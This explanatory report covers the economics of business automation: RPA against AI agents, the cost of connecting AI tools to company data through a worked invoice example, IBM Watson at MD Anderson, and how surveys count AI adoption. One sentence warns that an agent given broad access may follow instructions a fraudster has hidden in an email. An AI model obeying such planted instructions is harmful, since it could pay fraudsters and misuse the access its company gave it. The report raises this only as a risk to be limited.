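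Even on these figures, an agent could be the better choice for a rare task. An agent costs about 16 cents more per report than a robot, but if the robot costs $10,000 a year to maintain, as in the earlier example, an agent that needed no maintenance would be cheaper below about 64,000 reports a year. Real agents need some checking, which lowers the threshold, but many of the minor processes on a typical company's list fall far below it. Agents could therefore make some of the seventh to tenth processes worth automating.

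Changes to software still affect agents, though not always for the worse. Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, gave agents the same tasks, unchanged, on old and new releases of six desktop programs. The agents used programming commands instead of the screen. With both models tested, they did better on the newest release of every program than on the oldest. With one small model, success in the mapping program QGIS rose from 33% to 65%. An upgrade that would break a robot's script can therefore help an agent, but a company can't know how an upgrade will affect its own agent without retesting it.

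Screen-based agents vary widely in how well they cope with disruption. In *RealGUINoise* (2026), which tested agents on deliberately disturbed interfaces, performance fell by 6.6% for Anthropic's computer-use agent and by 41.4% for Browser-Use, which Schulz and colleagues adapted for their agent. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) still recommends stable layouts and consistent controls for software that agents will operate.

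Programmes also stall for reasons that have little to do with screens. An agent can't know that one customer's invoices follow a special rule if the rule exists only in a clerk's memory. In *TILES* (2026), giving five models a prepared collection of company information raised their accuracy by 64 percentage points on questions that only the customer's own systems could answer. *kw-bench* (2026) summarises an experiment in which an agent handled simple tasks in an ERP system without special tools, but ignored constraints and became overconfident as tasks grew more complex. A robot that meets an unfamiliar case often stops and leaves it to a clerk, whereas an agent may finish the job wrongly. Staff will also drift to other work whether a script or a model frees their time.

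Many companies will probably combine RPA with AI agents. Established RPA platforms now let users add agents as steps in an automated process, according to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026). For example, an agent can read a customer's email and send it to the right person, while scripted steps handle the regular work.

Agents may also work without screens. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared ways of connecting agents to three business systems, including an ERP suite, and found that agents typing commands did at least as well as those clicking through screens. Companies bought RPA largely to avoid connecting their systems directly, but many may have to do that work to get the best results from agents.

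## What it costs to connect a tool to a company's data

Most automation tools other than RPA need a direct link to a company's data, and building that link often costs more than the tool. RPA doesn't need one, but software fees were still a small part of the costs in Forrester's model for Blue Prism.

Suppose a building-supplies company receives 100,000 invoices a year. It wants an AI tool to compare each one with the order and the delivery record, approve it if they agree and send it to a clerk if they don't. One invoice comes from a supplier called Hartley Tools, for ten boxes of work gloves. Before the tool can handle it reliably, the company has eight jobs to do:

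1. Locating the data. The invoice arrives in a shared mailbox, the order is in the ERP system and the delivery record is in a separate warehouse program. The agreed price is in a contract on one buyer's laptop, which the project team discovers only by asking her.
2. Getting access. The tool needs an account on each system, and somebody has to decide what it may read and change. The mailbox also contains staff expense claims, which the tool has no reason to read. An outside firm runs the warehouse program and wants a contract before it shares anything.
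3. Matching records. Hartley is supplier 4471 in the ERP system, "H. Tools" in the warehouse program and, since a merger, "Hartley Group" on its invoices. The company needs a table that links the three.
4. Cleaning. The order is for 1,000 pairs of gloves and the invoice is for ten boxes, so someone has to record that a box holds 100 pairs. Someone also has to close hundreds of old orders that are still marked as open.
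5. Labelling. Clerks go through a few thousand past invoices and mark the correct decision on each, so that the company can train the tool or at least test it.
6. Building the feed. Developers write software that sends each new invoice to the tool with its order and delivery record, then enters the decision in the ERP system. If the warehouse sends its records only at night, an invoice that arrives on the day of delivery will look like a bill for missing goods.
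7. Monitoring. Someone checks a sample of decisions every week and looks for sudden changes, such as a jump in the number of invoices going to clerks.
8. Repairing. The warehouse firm renumbers its products, and the gloves no longer match the order. A developer has to find out why and update the table.

Matching suppliers across two systems is hard because the number of possible pairs grows so fast. If each system lists 5,000 suppliers, there are 25 million pairs. Developers usually have a program compare only suppliers that share something, such as a postcode, and score how similar they are. Clerks then decide the doubtful pairs. A missed match only sends an invoice to a clerk, but a false match could lead to paying the wrong company, so it makes sense to accept only close matches, even though this leaves more work for the clerks.

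A pilot can avoid nearly all of the cost of connecting a tool to a company's data. For a trial on 500 invoices, an employee can export the orders to a spreadsheet, correct the supplier names by hand and leave out the awkward cases. The trial may measure the minutes saved quite accurately, but it provides almost no information about that cost.

### When the connection pays for itself

A simple formula combines the savings with the costs:

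Yearly value = tasks × minutes saved per task × wage per minute × share of cases covered × share of savings realised − licence − maintenance − (integration cost ÷ years of use)

The numbers in this example are invented. The tool saves six minutes on each of 100,000 invoices, and a clerk costs £0.50 a minute, so the largest possible saving is £300,000 a year. The tool can handle only 70% of the invoices, which reduces the saving to £210,000. Half of the freed time turns into lower costs or more output, which leaves £105,000.

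The licence and maintenance each cost £40,000 a year. Integration cost £200,000, or £50,000 a year if the company uses the tool for four years. The total is £130,000 a year, so the company loses £25,000 a year even though the tool works.

| | Assumed | Needed to break even if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices per year | 100,000 | About 124,000 |
| Minutes saved per invoice | 6 | About 7.4 |
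| Share of invoices covered | 70% | About 87% |
| Share of savings realised | 50% | About 62% |
| Yearly licence | £40,000 | £15,000 |
| Yearly maintenance | £40,000 | £15,000 |
| Integration cost | £200,000 | £100,000 |
| Years of use | 4 | 8 |

Two modest improvements together would also be enough. With 80% of invoices covered and 60% of the savings realised, the company gains £14,000 a year.

The result also depends on when the company does the calculation. Once it has spent the £200,000, it can't recover that money by dropping the tool. Keeping the tool brings in £105,000 a year and costs £80,000, so the finance director would be right to keep it, even though she would have been right not to buy it. A survey would count this company as a satisfied user with AI in production.

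A second tool can also change the answer. Suppose the company later buys software that warns of supplier price rises and uses the same connected records. If it saves as much as the invoice tool, has the same licence and maintenance costs, and needs only £40,000 of extra integration, the company gains £15,000 a year from it. The first project paid for a connection that made the second one worthwhile. This is a reason to invest in data, but only if the company adds the second tool.

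### Big data, bought before anyone chose a use

Around 2010, many companies bought "big data" platforms, which store and process very large collections of records. In *Artificial Intelligence Hype Meets Reality* (Vanian, 2019), Brad Fisher of the consulting firm KPMG said that some companies had spent as much as $60 million on this infrastructure before deciding what to use it for. Many projects stalled, and the data "just sat there". In the formula, these companies paid for integration while the number of tasks was still zero.

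Fisher's account is an anecdote from a consultant who sells advice on data, and he didn't say how many companies made this mistake. He thought many had learned from it and were now choosing a use for machine learning before deploying it. Executives had also become more patient. In KPMG's 2019 survey of 400 executives with AI projects under way, 51% expected to wait three to five years for a significant return, up from 28% a year earlier.

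### What machine learning needed around it

The machine-learning wave ran from roughly 2012, when deep learning (training large networks of simple calculating units) began to greatly improve image recognition, to 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Google had more experience than almost any other company in putting such systems into routine use. In 2015 Google engineers Sculley, Holt and colleagues warned in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that machine-learning systems were relatively quick and cheap to build and launch, but difficult and expensive to maintain.

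"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems", a 2015 paper by Google engineers, suggests that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data into and out of the model. This often-quoted estimate applies to systems built around general-purpose packages, and the engineers offered it as a possibility without counting any code. It's also a share of code, so it doesn't mean that 95% of the money goes on glue code.

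They explain that upkeep is expensive because a machine-learning model may keep running and give worse answers when something it depends on disappears, whereas a conventional program often stops with an error message. In one of their examples, a company replaces its product numbers but leaves the old ones in the system, and the model still relies on them for some products. A year later, a programmer deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model's predictions get worse.

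Correcting an error in a company's data can make a tool that relies on it less accurate. Suppose the building-supplies company's risk scores for its suppliers have always been 10% too high. A model trained on past invoices will have adjusted to that. If another department fixes the scores without telling anyone, the model will start to treat risky suppliers as safe. Sculley and colleagues recommend keeping a frozen copy of such data until somebody has tested the new version, although the copy goes out of date.

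Another group at Google, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), interviewed 53 people in India, the United States and Africa for *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*. The interviewees were building AI for purposes such as detecting cancer, assessing loans and preventing poaching. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", which the researchers defined as a chain of harmful effects that starts with a problem in the data, and 45% had experienced two or more in a single project.

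One team trained a model to detect eye disease using clean images, and it failed on images with tiny specks of dust. Another system stopped detecting traffic offences when its roadside camera moved. Some of these faults took two or three years to appear, almost always after launch. About a fifth of the interviewees described chains of problems that began with poor documentation, which sometimes forced teams to discard a whole dataset.

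The 92% counts interviewees who had at least one cascade, whether it wasted a few weeks or ended the project, so it is not a failure rate. The researchers also chose fields where data are scarce and found many interviewees through personal contacts. A company's invoices are already digital, so its data problems should be milder. The study is most useful as evidence of how data faults develop, and especially of how long they can stay hidden.

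Companies that sell data services soon picked up the study by Sambasivan and colleagues. Scale AI, which sells labelled data, discussed it in *Doing the Data Work to Mitigate Data Cascades* (2021), a few months after it appeared. Tamr, which sells software for matching records, summarised it and added that "modern data mastering" could help. But that software wouldn't change the incentives and training that Sambasivan and colleagues blamed for much of the problem. The people they interviewed got promotions and prestige from building models and had rarely learned how to collect or document data.

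### The claim that data preparation is 80% of the work

The claim that preparing data takes 80% of the work in a data project predates the machine-learning wave. An early source is a 2003 textbook by Tamraparni Dasu and Theodore Johnson, researchers at AT&T. They wrote that, in their experience, exploring and cleaning data made up 80% of the effort that determines most of a project's value. Their estimate included exploration, which is a large part of the analysis itself, but later writers often cited the book for the claim that cleaning and preparation alone take 80% of the time.

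In 2014 The New York Times reported that data scientists spent 50 to 80% of their time collecting and preparing data, according to interviews and expert estimates. The 80% figure became the popular one.

In 2016 CrowdFlower, a company that sold data cleaning and labelling, asked about 80 data scientists which task took up most of their time. Of these, 60% named cleaning and organising data, and 19% named collecting it. Forbes added the two figures and reported that data preparation accounts for about 80% of data scientists' work. But 79% was the share of respondents whose biggest task was data preparation. Someone who spends 40% of her time on cleaning and 30% on each of two other tasks would be among them.

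In 2020 the software company Anaconda asked data scientists how they divided their time, and they reported spending about 45% of it loading and cleaning data. The survey left out other people whose work is needed, such as the buyer who explains where the contract is and the security staff who approve the tool's account, so the figure could underestimate the time a whole project spends on data.

### Which tasks were worth automating

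In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) calculated whether computer vision, machine learning that interprets images, would break even across much of the American economy. They identified 414 tasks that a vision system might do, such as checking products for defects, and asked people familiar with each job how accurate the work has to be. They then estimated the cost of a system that accurate and compared it with what companies pay people for the same work.

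Only 23% of the pay for vision tasks went to work that was worth automating. About 36% of jobs included at least one vision task, but only 8% included one that an employer would save money by automating. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* estimates that 80% of vision tasks could technically be automated. It attributes the gap between what is feasible and what is worth automating to the cost of adapting AI to each company's needs.

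Svanberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small bakery, where five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients, which is worth about $14,000 a year. The researchers' standard system costs $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. Their "bare-bones" version, with free data and free computing, costs $165,000 plus $122,840 a year. Over five years, at a 5% discount rate, the bare-bones system costs about $720,000, while the bakers' time is worth roughly $65,000.

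The cost figures are the weakest part of the study. The building and maintenance costs come from a single project, which predicted changes over time and did not involve images. The researchers varied their cost assumptions one at a time. The share worth automating stayed at or below 33% when they cut engineering costs by four-fifths or assumed cheaper data, but it reached 49% when they assumed the bare-bones system for every task.

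The 23% figure is too generous in one respect, because it counts all the time workers spend on a task as a saving. But the bakery would still need five bakers if each had 6% less to do. A laboratory that MIT runs with IBM, which sells AI, funded the study. The funding hasn't obviously biased the results in AI's favor, though IBM could benefit from the conclusion that AI becomes more attractive when one provider serves many companies.

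*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), a follow-up by the same research group, explains why companies often shouldn't try to automate a whole task. A ready-made model already provides some accuracy, and each further improvement costs more than the last, so the cheapest choice is often to let AI do only part of the work. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues estimate that about 11% of the pay for vision tasks is worth automating when each company builds its own system. The earlier study's figure was 23%, but the two studies calculate savings differently, so the drop doesn't show that AI became a worse investment.

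By the same reasoning, each additional percentage point of invoice coverage is worth £1,500 a year, or £6,000 over four years, so raising coverage from 70% to 80% is worthwhile only if it costs less than £60,000. If the last 10% of invoices are handwritten, in foreign currencies or in dispute, leaving them to clerks is probably cheaper.

Li and colleagues found that far more tasks become worth automating when one service can spread its development costs over all the companies that need it. Hartley's invoice could become cheap to read this way, because every company receives invoices and a vendor can train one system for thousands of customers. But each customer still has its own mailbox, supplier numbers and warehouse program to connect.

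### Watson at MD Anderson

The best-known failure of the machine-learning wave was at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. MD Anderson (2013) announced in October that it was using IBM's Watson in its "mission to eradicate cancer". Watson was a question-answering system that became famous in 2011 by winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The center planned for Watson to read patients' records, test results and medical journals, and help doctors choose treatments.

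The centre paid IBM $39 million for a project originally contracted at $2.4 million, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Reality Check for IBM's AI Ambitions* (2017). The centre also paid the consulting firm PwC nearly $23 million, mainly for a business plan. IBM ended its support in September 2016, and the system never got beyond pilot tests.

The model may have been fairly good. In a University of Texas audit quoted by Ars Technica, medical staff said that Watson had reached nearly 90% accuracy in internal tests on lung cancer. IBM called the pilot a success. But the centre had replaced its medical records system during the project, and the developers had trained Watson on the old one. Staff told the auditors that before testing could resume, Watson would need a connection to the new system and updated information on drugs and clinical trials. Nobody had done the last of the eight jobs,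 which is repair after a source changes.

People who have studied the case disagree about how much the data mattered. Lynda Chin, who led the project, named messy medical records as one of its obstacles. Dinsmore, in *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, argues that messy records may have slowed the project but didn't end it. Eighteen months into the project, after seeing the records for itself, the team asked for another $14 million to cover five more types of leukaemia. Dinsmore blames poor leadership and a failure to find out whether other hospitals wanted the product. Chin told the auditors that partner hospitals had shown little engagement or interest.

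The auditors' evidence supports much of Dinsmore's argument. Chin treated the work as research and did not take it through the IT department's approval process, although that department would have been well placed to connect Watson to the new records. *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*, in Becker's Hospital Review, notes that the audit covered management and technology problems and did not assess whether the advice was medically sound. The audit therefore doesn't show whether a well-run project would have helped patients.

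The economics were also doubtful. Dinsmore quotes a contract term under which the centre would pay IBM about a third of the value it got from Watson once the system was fully operational, with a minimum of $450,000 a month. The first version dealt with one type of blood disorder, for which he says the centre treated about 300 patients a year. With only those patients, the minimum fee would have been $18,000 each, before the centre's own costs. Adding more cancers would have spread the fee over more patients, which may be one reason the project kept expanding.

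### What generative AI makes cheaper

Generative AI lowers several of these costs. A model can read a scanned page or a letter in German without training on the company's own invoices. A few hundred labelled cases may therefore be enough to test the tool, whereas training one might have taken thousands. Models can also suggest which supplier names refer to the same company, and AI agents can write most of the software that connects one system to another. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting AI models to other software. Other developers adopted it, so a vendor can build one connection and use it with several models.

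The next table divides the invented £200,000 among the jobs and guesses how much generative AI might save on each.

| Work | Without generative AI | With it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating data and agreeing access | £60,000 | £60,000 | Decisions by the people responsible for each system |
| Matching and cleaning | £60,000 | £30,000 | Choosing between records that disagree |
| Labelling | £30,000 | £10,000 | Cases for testing |
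| Building the feed | £50,000 | £10,000 | Reviewing and testing the code |
| Total | £200,000 | £110,000 | |

Cheaper integration cuts the yearly loss from £25,000 to £2,500. If the model's ability to read untidy documents raises coverage from 70% to 85%, the company also gains £20,000 a year, though the price of running the model could offset some of that gain.

Finding data and agreeing on access to it make up 30% of the first total and 55% of the second. Better models don't help much with this work, because a model can't grant itself permission to read the warehouse records. Giving it broad access to avoid the delay is risky, because an agent may follow instructions that a fraudster has hidden in an email. A company can reduce this risk by limiting what the agent may see and pay, but somebody has to set those limits and keep them up to date.

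Company records can conflict. Suppose a contract for gloves lists a price of £4.10 a pair, while the ERP system lists £4.30. A model can find the difference in seconds and make a good guess about the cause. But if the buyer agreed to the higher price by telephone, the explanation isn't in any document and has to come from her. The company may then need a rule about which record to use in future.

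The company also remains responsible for the payments the tool makes. Suppose the tool handles 70,000 invoices a year and makes one costly mistake per thousand beyond those clerks would have made. At £500 each, the 70 mistakes cost £35,000 a year, more than the original project's loss. Having a clerk spend a minute approving each payment would reduce the realised saving by £17,500, so under these assumptions the check is worth it if the clerk catches more than half of the mistakes. A more accurate model might make the check unnecessary for small bills.

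### Engineers from the AI companies

AI developers now do some of this work themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic employ "forward-deployed engineers", who work closely with a customer's staff to connect a model to the customer's systems and adapt it to their work. The data-analysis company Palantir made the role well known years earlier. The practice suggests that a capable model alone often isn't enough to win or keep a large customer. Developers have other reasons to pay for it, such as learning what customers need and making it harder for them to switch to a competitor.

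These engineers can make an early customer's return look better than later customers should expect. Suppose a developer sends two engineers to the building-supplies company for four months, free of charge. If each costs £150,000 a year, the developer has contributed £100,000, half of the original integration cost, and the project breaks even. A second company that reads about this result and pays for its own integration would lose £25,000 a year. When the engineers leave, the first company needs staff who understand what they built. Many of the expert systems Gill traced fell out of use because nobody managed that handover.

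### Abandoned projects and the people who explain them

Recent survey reports often attribute disappointing AI projects to data problems. Teradata's *Companies keep spending on AI despite roadblocks on returns* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 senior technology and data leaders. In that survey, 90% expected to spend more on AI agents in the next year, but only 37% reported a measurable effect on their business. Teradata, which sells data platforms, names misaligned data as a root cause.

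Part of that conclusion follows from how Teradata sorted the companies. It placed only 7% of them in its most advanced group, whose members by definition had already "harmonized and enriched" their data. Testing the explanation would require measuring data quality and returns separately and checking whether they are correlated. The 37% also matches McKinsey's share of respondents who attribute any operating profit to AI, but Teradata asked about business impact, so one figure doesn't confirm the other.

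The other 63% saw at most "a small or emerging positive return", a group that includes companies with modest gains and companies with none. The invoice project would be in that group for its first four years, as would a project about to become profitable.

In November, the technology website TechRadar covered a survey on abandoned projects under a headline that combines the advice *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'* with the finding that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects over unclear goals (Hale, 2026). Better data wouldn't fix an unclear goal, since the companies that spent up to $60 million on big-data platforms had plenty of data and no agreed use for it. Abandoning a project can also be the right decision. If the building-supplies company had worked out the cost of integration during its pilot and stopped there, it would have avoided spending £200,000, but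 it would have appeared in a survey as a firm that abandoned its project.

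## How AI adoption is counted

In the second half of 2025, published estimates of the share of organisations using AI ranged from 10%, in a US government survey, to 88%, in McKinsey's worldwide one. The surveys asked different people different questions, so both figures could be right.

A hypothetical town has ten employers: nine shops with five staff each and a factory with 255. Only the factory uses AI, and 60 of its staff work with it. So 10% of employers use AI, 85% of workers have an employer that does, and 20% of workers use it themselves. If five people use it every day, under 2% of workers are daily users. Real surveys also differ in what they count as AI and how recently somebody must have used it.

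### What the Census Bureau asked

The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 companies every two weeks, rotating through a sample of 1.2 million so that each company receives it about every 12 weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports about 20,000 replies per round in late 2025.

Until October 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes was 3.8% in autumn 2023 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services*, 2023) and 10% by October 2025 (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, 2026). The Bureau's statisticians explain in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) that the question concerned production, not simple tasks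 such as drafting emails. A building-supplies company that used AI only to check invoices could therefore have answered no.

In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", so the same company would now answer yes. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by Kent Applied, a consultancy that advises healthcare organisations on AI, lists the results since then.

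| Two weeks ending | What the Bureau asked about | Businesses using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early October 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | 10% |
| November 16, 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| April 19, 2026 | AI in any business function | 19.8% |
| October 4, 2026 | AI in any business function | 24.6% |
| October 18, 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 24.2% |
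| November 1, 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 25.0% |

The share of companies reporting AI use rose by about seven percentage points in the six weeks when the survey's wording changed. Under the old wording, it had risen by 4.0 points in a year. Poleg fitted a slightly steeper trend of 4.4 points a year in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*. Either rate would add about half a point in six weeks. Companies' plans implied faster growth, with 14% expecting to be using AI in production within six months, but even that rate would add only about one point in six weeks. The new wording therefore accounts for at least six of the seven points.

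Allen found that changing the question's wording had the largest proportional effect in manufacturing, where reported use rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, compared with 10.6 points, or 47%, in professional services. This makes sense because an accounting firm that drafts a client's report with AI is using it to produce its service, while a factory whose office staff draft reports with AI isn't using it to produce goods.

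*The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, from Ramp, which provides company payment cards, argues that "goods and services" in the old question was vague, particularly for software companies, and that the question missed AI used in finance, sales and customer service. These objections are fair if adoption means any use at all. But the old question was closer to asking whether AI had entered a company's main work, and the 10% figure was still useful for that purpose.

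### Growth since the wording changed

The Bureau asked the same question from November 2025 to early October 2026, and the share rose from 17.3% to 24.6%. That gain of 7.3 points in 46 weeks was roughly twice the old pace, but proportional growth slowed. The share rose by 42% in those 46 weeks, compared with 68% in the last full year of the old question. A writer could use the same survey to argue that adoption was speeding up or slowing down.

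Multiplying the growth within each period, which leaves out the jump between questions, gives an estimate of a little under fourfold growth in AI use from 2023 to November 2026. Comparing the 3.8% of 2023 directly with the 25.0% of November 2026 includes that jump and gives more than sixfold growth. The lower estimate is still rough because it assumes that production uses and office uses grew at the same rate.

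The Bureau changed its wording again in October 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) traces the change to an executive order. Companies now answer a question about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the Bureau used to call it AI. The share fell by 0.4 points in the first round and rose by 0.8 in the next, so any effect of the new wording seems to be small.

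Companies in this survey have recently underestimated their own adoption. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), citing Goldman Sachs's analysis of the Census data, reports that the 25.0% adoption rate is 2.3 points higher than companies had predicted six months earlier. Another 28.2% expect to use AI within the next six months, and more than 60% of computing and publishing businesses already do.

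The remaining 75% includes respondents who said they didn't know whether their business used AI, as well as those who said no. In late 2025, 10 to 11% of respondents said they didn't know. Excluding them would have raised that year's final figure from 18% to about 20%.

### Counting companies or counting their workers

About 95% of American companies have fewer than 50 employees, and they employ about 27% of workers. Those with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of companies and employ 56% of workers, and they use AI more. In late March 2026, 35.3% of these large companies told the Census Bureau that they used AI. By early October, Willison's average of six surveys had reached 40.7% for them, compared with 21 to 24% for the size groups below 50 employees.

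The choice of weights can change the measured adoption rate a lot. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 working paper based on extra questions in the Census survey, puts AI use from November 2025 to January 2026 at 18% if every company counts equally and 32% if each counts in proportion to its staff. Both figures use the same survey answers, so the 14-point difference comes entirely from the weights.

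In November 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked senior executives a similar question in its Survey of Business Uncertainty. The survey also weighted companies by number of employees, and it estimated adoption at 78% for AI overall and 54% for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Allen attributes most of the gap between the Census Bureau's 18% and the Atlanta Fed's 78% to differences in the samples and in the unit counted. The Census figure rises to 32% when weighted, which suggests that weighting explains only 14 of the 60 points.

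Allen suggests several other causes. Companies that answer the Census survey regularly may still assume that the Bureau is interested only in substantial uses of AI. The person who fills in the form at a large company may not know what other departments are doing, while a senior executive would more likely know. Executives may also feel pressure to present their companies as efficient and up to date, which would raise the Atlanta figure. Allen doesn't estimate how much each cause contributes.

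The 78% is best read as an upper limit on the share of workers who have access to AI through their employer, since a warehouse worker counts towards it if the marketing department uses a chatbot. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of companies used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but average use was only an hour and a half a week. In the Census data, 57% of the companies that used AI applied it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Bureau asked about.

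### How often a worker uses it

Surveys of workers avoid having one person answer for a whole company, but their results depend heavily on how often someone has to use AI to count as a user.

| Minimum use at work | Share of US workers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| A few times a year | 53% | Gallup, third quarter of 2026 |
| Once a month | 45% | Northeastern University, summer 2026 |
| Once a week | 28% | Gallup and two partners, published October 2026 |
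| Every day | 16% | Gallup, third quarter of 2026 |

The highest and lowest of these figures come from the polling company Gallup's report *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026). The monthly figure comes from *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a survey of 38,375 adults and counts self-employed and gig workers as well as employees. The weekly figure comes from a two-year study reported in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026). Because the four figures come from three surveys, the differences between them are only approximate.

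Frequency of use doesn't explain every difference. The Real-Time Population Survey, run by academic economists, found in November 2025 that 35% of the workforce had used generative AI for work in the previous week. That is higher than Chalfant's 28%, although the 35% figure is almost a year older and covers only generative AI. The survey recruits respondents online, where people may be more comfortable with AI than average. People asked "do you use AI?" may also not think of every tool that contains it.

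Surveys can report daily use as a share of all workers or of only those who use AI, and the two are easy to confuse. The same academic survey found that 41% of the workforce used generative AI and 12% used it daily, so 29% of users were daily users. A different survey in December 2025 found a similar share of daily users among workers who use it, 33%, but comparing that figure with the 12% makes daily use look almost three times as high.

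The share of Gallup respondents who report using AI daily has doubled since mid-2025, when it was 8%. This is stronger evidence of change than a comparison between two organisations' surveys, because Gallup asks about the same frequency each time. The figure also covers only regular use, so someone who has tried a chatbot once is less likely to be counted.

Workers can report use that their employers don't know about, such as pasting a customer's email into a free chatbot. They can also miss AI that their employers run in the background, such as software that flags suspicious payments. A worker survey therefore can't show whether a company has put a tool into production. Averages also hide how uneven the use is. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, 9% of workers said AI saved them at least eight hours a week, and those workers accounted for more than half of the hours saved.

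### McKinsey's rising series

McKinsey's adoption figure rose from 20% in 2017 to 47% in 2018, the year it first loosened its question. As with the Census Bureau's change, some of the increase must come from the looser question, but McKinsey's figures don't go back far enough to estimate how much adoption grew. The share was 78% in 2024, 88% in 2025 and 89% in 2026.

A survey that asks whether an organisation uses AI in "at least one" function is likely to produce a high figure for large companies. If each department independently has a 15% chance of using AI, a company with one department has a 15% chance of counting as a user, and a company with ten has an 80% chance. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 38% of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. McKinsey weights responses by each country's share of world output, which does not correct for company size.

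People who quote the series can also be unclear about who answered it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *comments on revision to the annual integrated economic survey* attributes the 78% to "workers surveyed". This is literally true, but a reader could take it to mean a poll of ordinary employees, when many of McKinsey's respondents are managers describing their whole organisation.

At 89%, the adoption figure has little room to rise, and companies could double or halve their use of AI without changing the figure much. It is still evidence that few large organisations are avoiding AI altogether.

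### Payments and usage records

Payment records don't depend on anyone's memory. Ramp publishes the share of its business customers that paid for an AI product or service in a given period, using transactions from more than 50,000 American companies. In late 2025 the share was roughly 45%, about two and a half times the Census Bureau's figure for the same months. Ramp's customers chose a fairly new financial technology firm to manage their spending, so they are probably quicker than most companies to buy other new software.

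Ramp counts a company as an adopter even if it pays for only one employee's $20 subscription. Benaich warned that payment data can miss free tools, and Ramp may also miss AI that is bundled into larger software packages or paid for through another bank. Ramp sells tools for managing company spending, so it benefits from attention to its index. Ramp's data are better for spotting changes in buying among the same customers than for estimating the share of all companies that use AI.

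AI developers have the most detailed records. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied organisations that bought, between January 2024 and March 2026, ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for large employers. They count an organisation as an adopter from the week it starts a paid, centrally managed account, though some of its employees may have used personal accounts for years before that.

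The amount of text the software produced for these customers grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that had bought it by June 2025, output grew nearly fourfold, so about half of the growth came from existing customers. That is a better sign than new sales alone, because customers who lose interest don't usually use a product more. But output is an imperfect measure of use, because it also rises if the model writes longer answers to the same number of questions.

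The records also show that early-career employees sent many more messages to AI than senior ones, and that marketing staff sent more than executives. Surveys of executives alone therefore rely on some of the lighter users to describe everyone else's AI use.

Chatterji and colleagues can't say how many companies use AI. Their comparison group of listed companies that haven't bought ChatGPT Enterprise may include enthusiastic users of Microsoft's or Anthropic's products. To avoid revealing commercially sensitive information, OpenAI also drew only a random sample of its listed customers for this part of the study, so readers can't calculate its market share. For the analysis of employees' jobs, the researchers excluded organisations that no longer had an active account six months after buying. Three of the five researchers worked for OpenAI, and the other two were paid contractors.

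### What large companies tell their investors

Yu and colleagues looked for evidence of deeper adoption in the annual reports that companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. They covered 510 companies from 2016 to 2025. A program first extracted every paragraph that contained a term such as "machine learning", because a whole report is too long to analyse reliably. A small language model, GPT-5-mini, then gave each company a score for each year:

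1. The company doesn't mention AI, or mentions it only as a risk, a future need or something competitors do.
2. It is exploring AI or building the capacity to use it.
3. It has built AI into particular products or processes but doesn't emphasise any financial effect.
4. It uses AI in production and expects a financial result, such as lower costs.
5. AI is central to its strategy and financial performance, and runs through its operations.

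For 2024, the insurer Everest scored 1 because it mentioned AI only when discussing the cost of new regulations. The payments company Fiserv scored 3 for using AI in customer service and fraud prevention, and Meta scored 5.

In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5, 10% scored 4 and 18% scored 1. In 2022, only 5% scored 4 or 5. Two-thirds of the companies that scored 5 are technology companies. At one point Yu and colleagues apply the two-thirds to scores of 4 and 5 together, but that doesn't fit their other figures. They count 76 technology companies, of which 62% scored 4 or 5. That is about 47 companies, less than half of the roughly 105 in the index with those scores.

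Annual reports have a legal advantage over surveys and press releases. A company's chief executive and finance chief have to certify the report, regulators can penalise materially false statements in it, and shareholders can sue. Lawyers therefore have a reason to remove a claim that AI has transformed the business if the company is only running a pilot. Nobody risks a lawsuit by overstating AI use on a consultant's questionnaire.

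The same caution leads to omissions. Companies only have to tell investors what is material, meaning important enough to affect an investment decision, so one that gives 10,000 employees a chatbot may not mention it. Apple scored 1 in all ten years, although its phones have long used machine learning to recognise their owners' faces. Amazon scored 1 until 2018. Some scores also change implausibly. The restaurant chain Chipotle went from 4 in 2018 to 1 in 2020, more likely because of the wording of its reports or a mistake by the scoring model than because it removed AI. The paper gives Best Buy's 2024 report a score of 2 in its examples and 1 in its full list.

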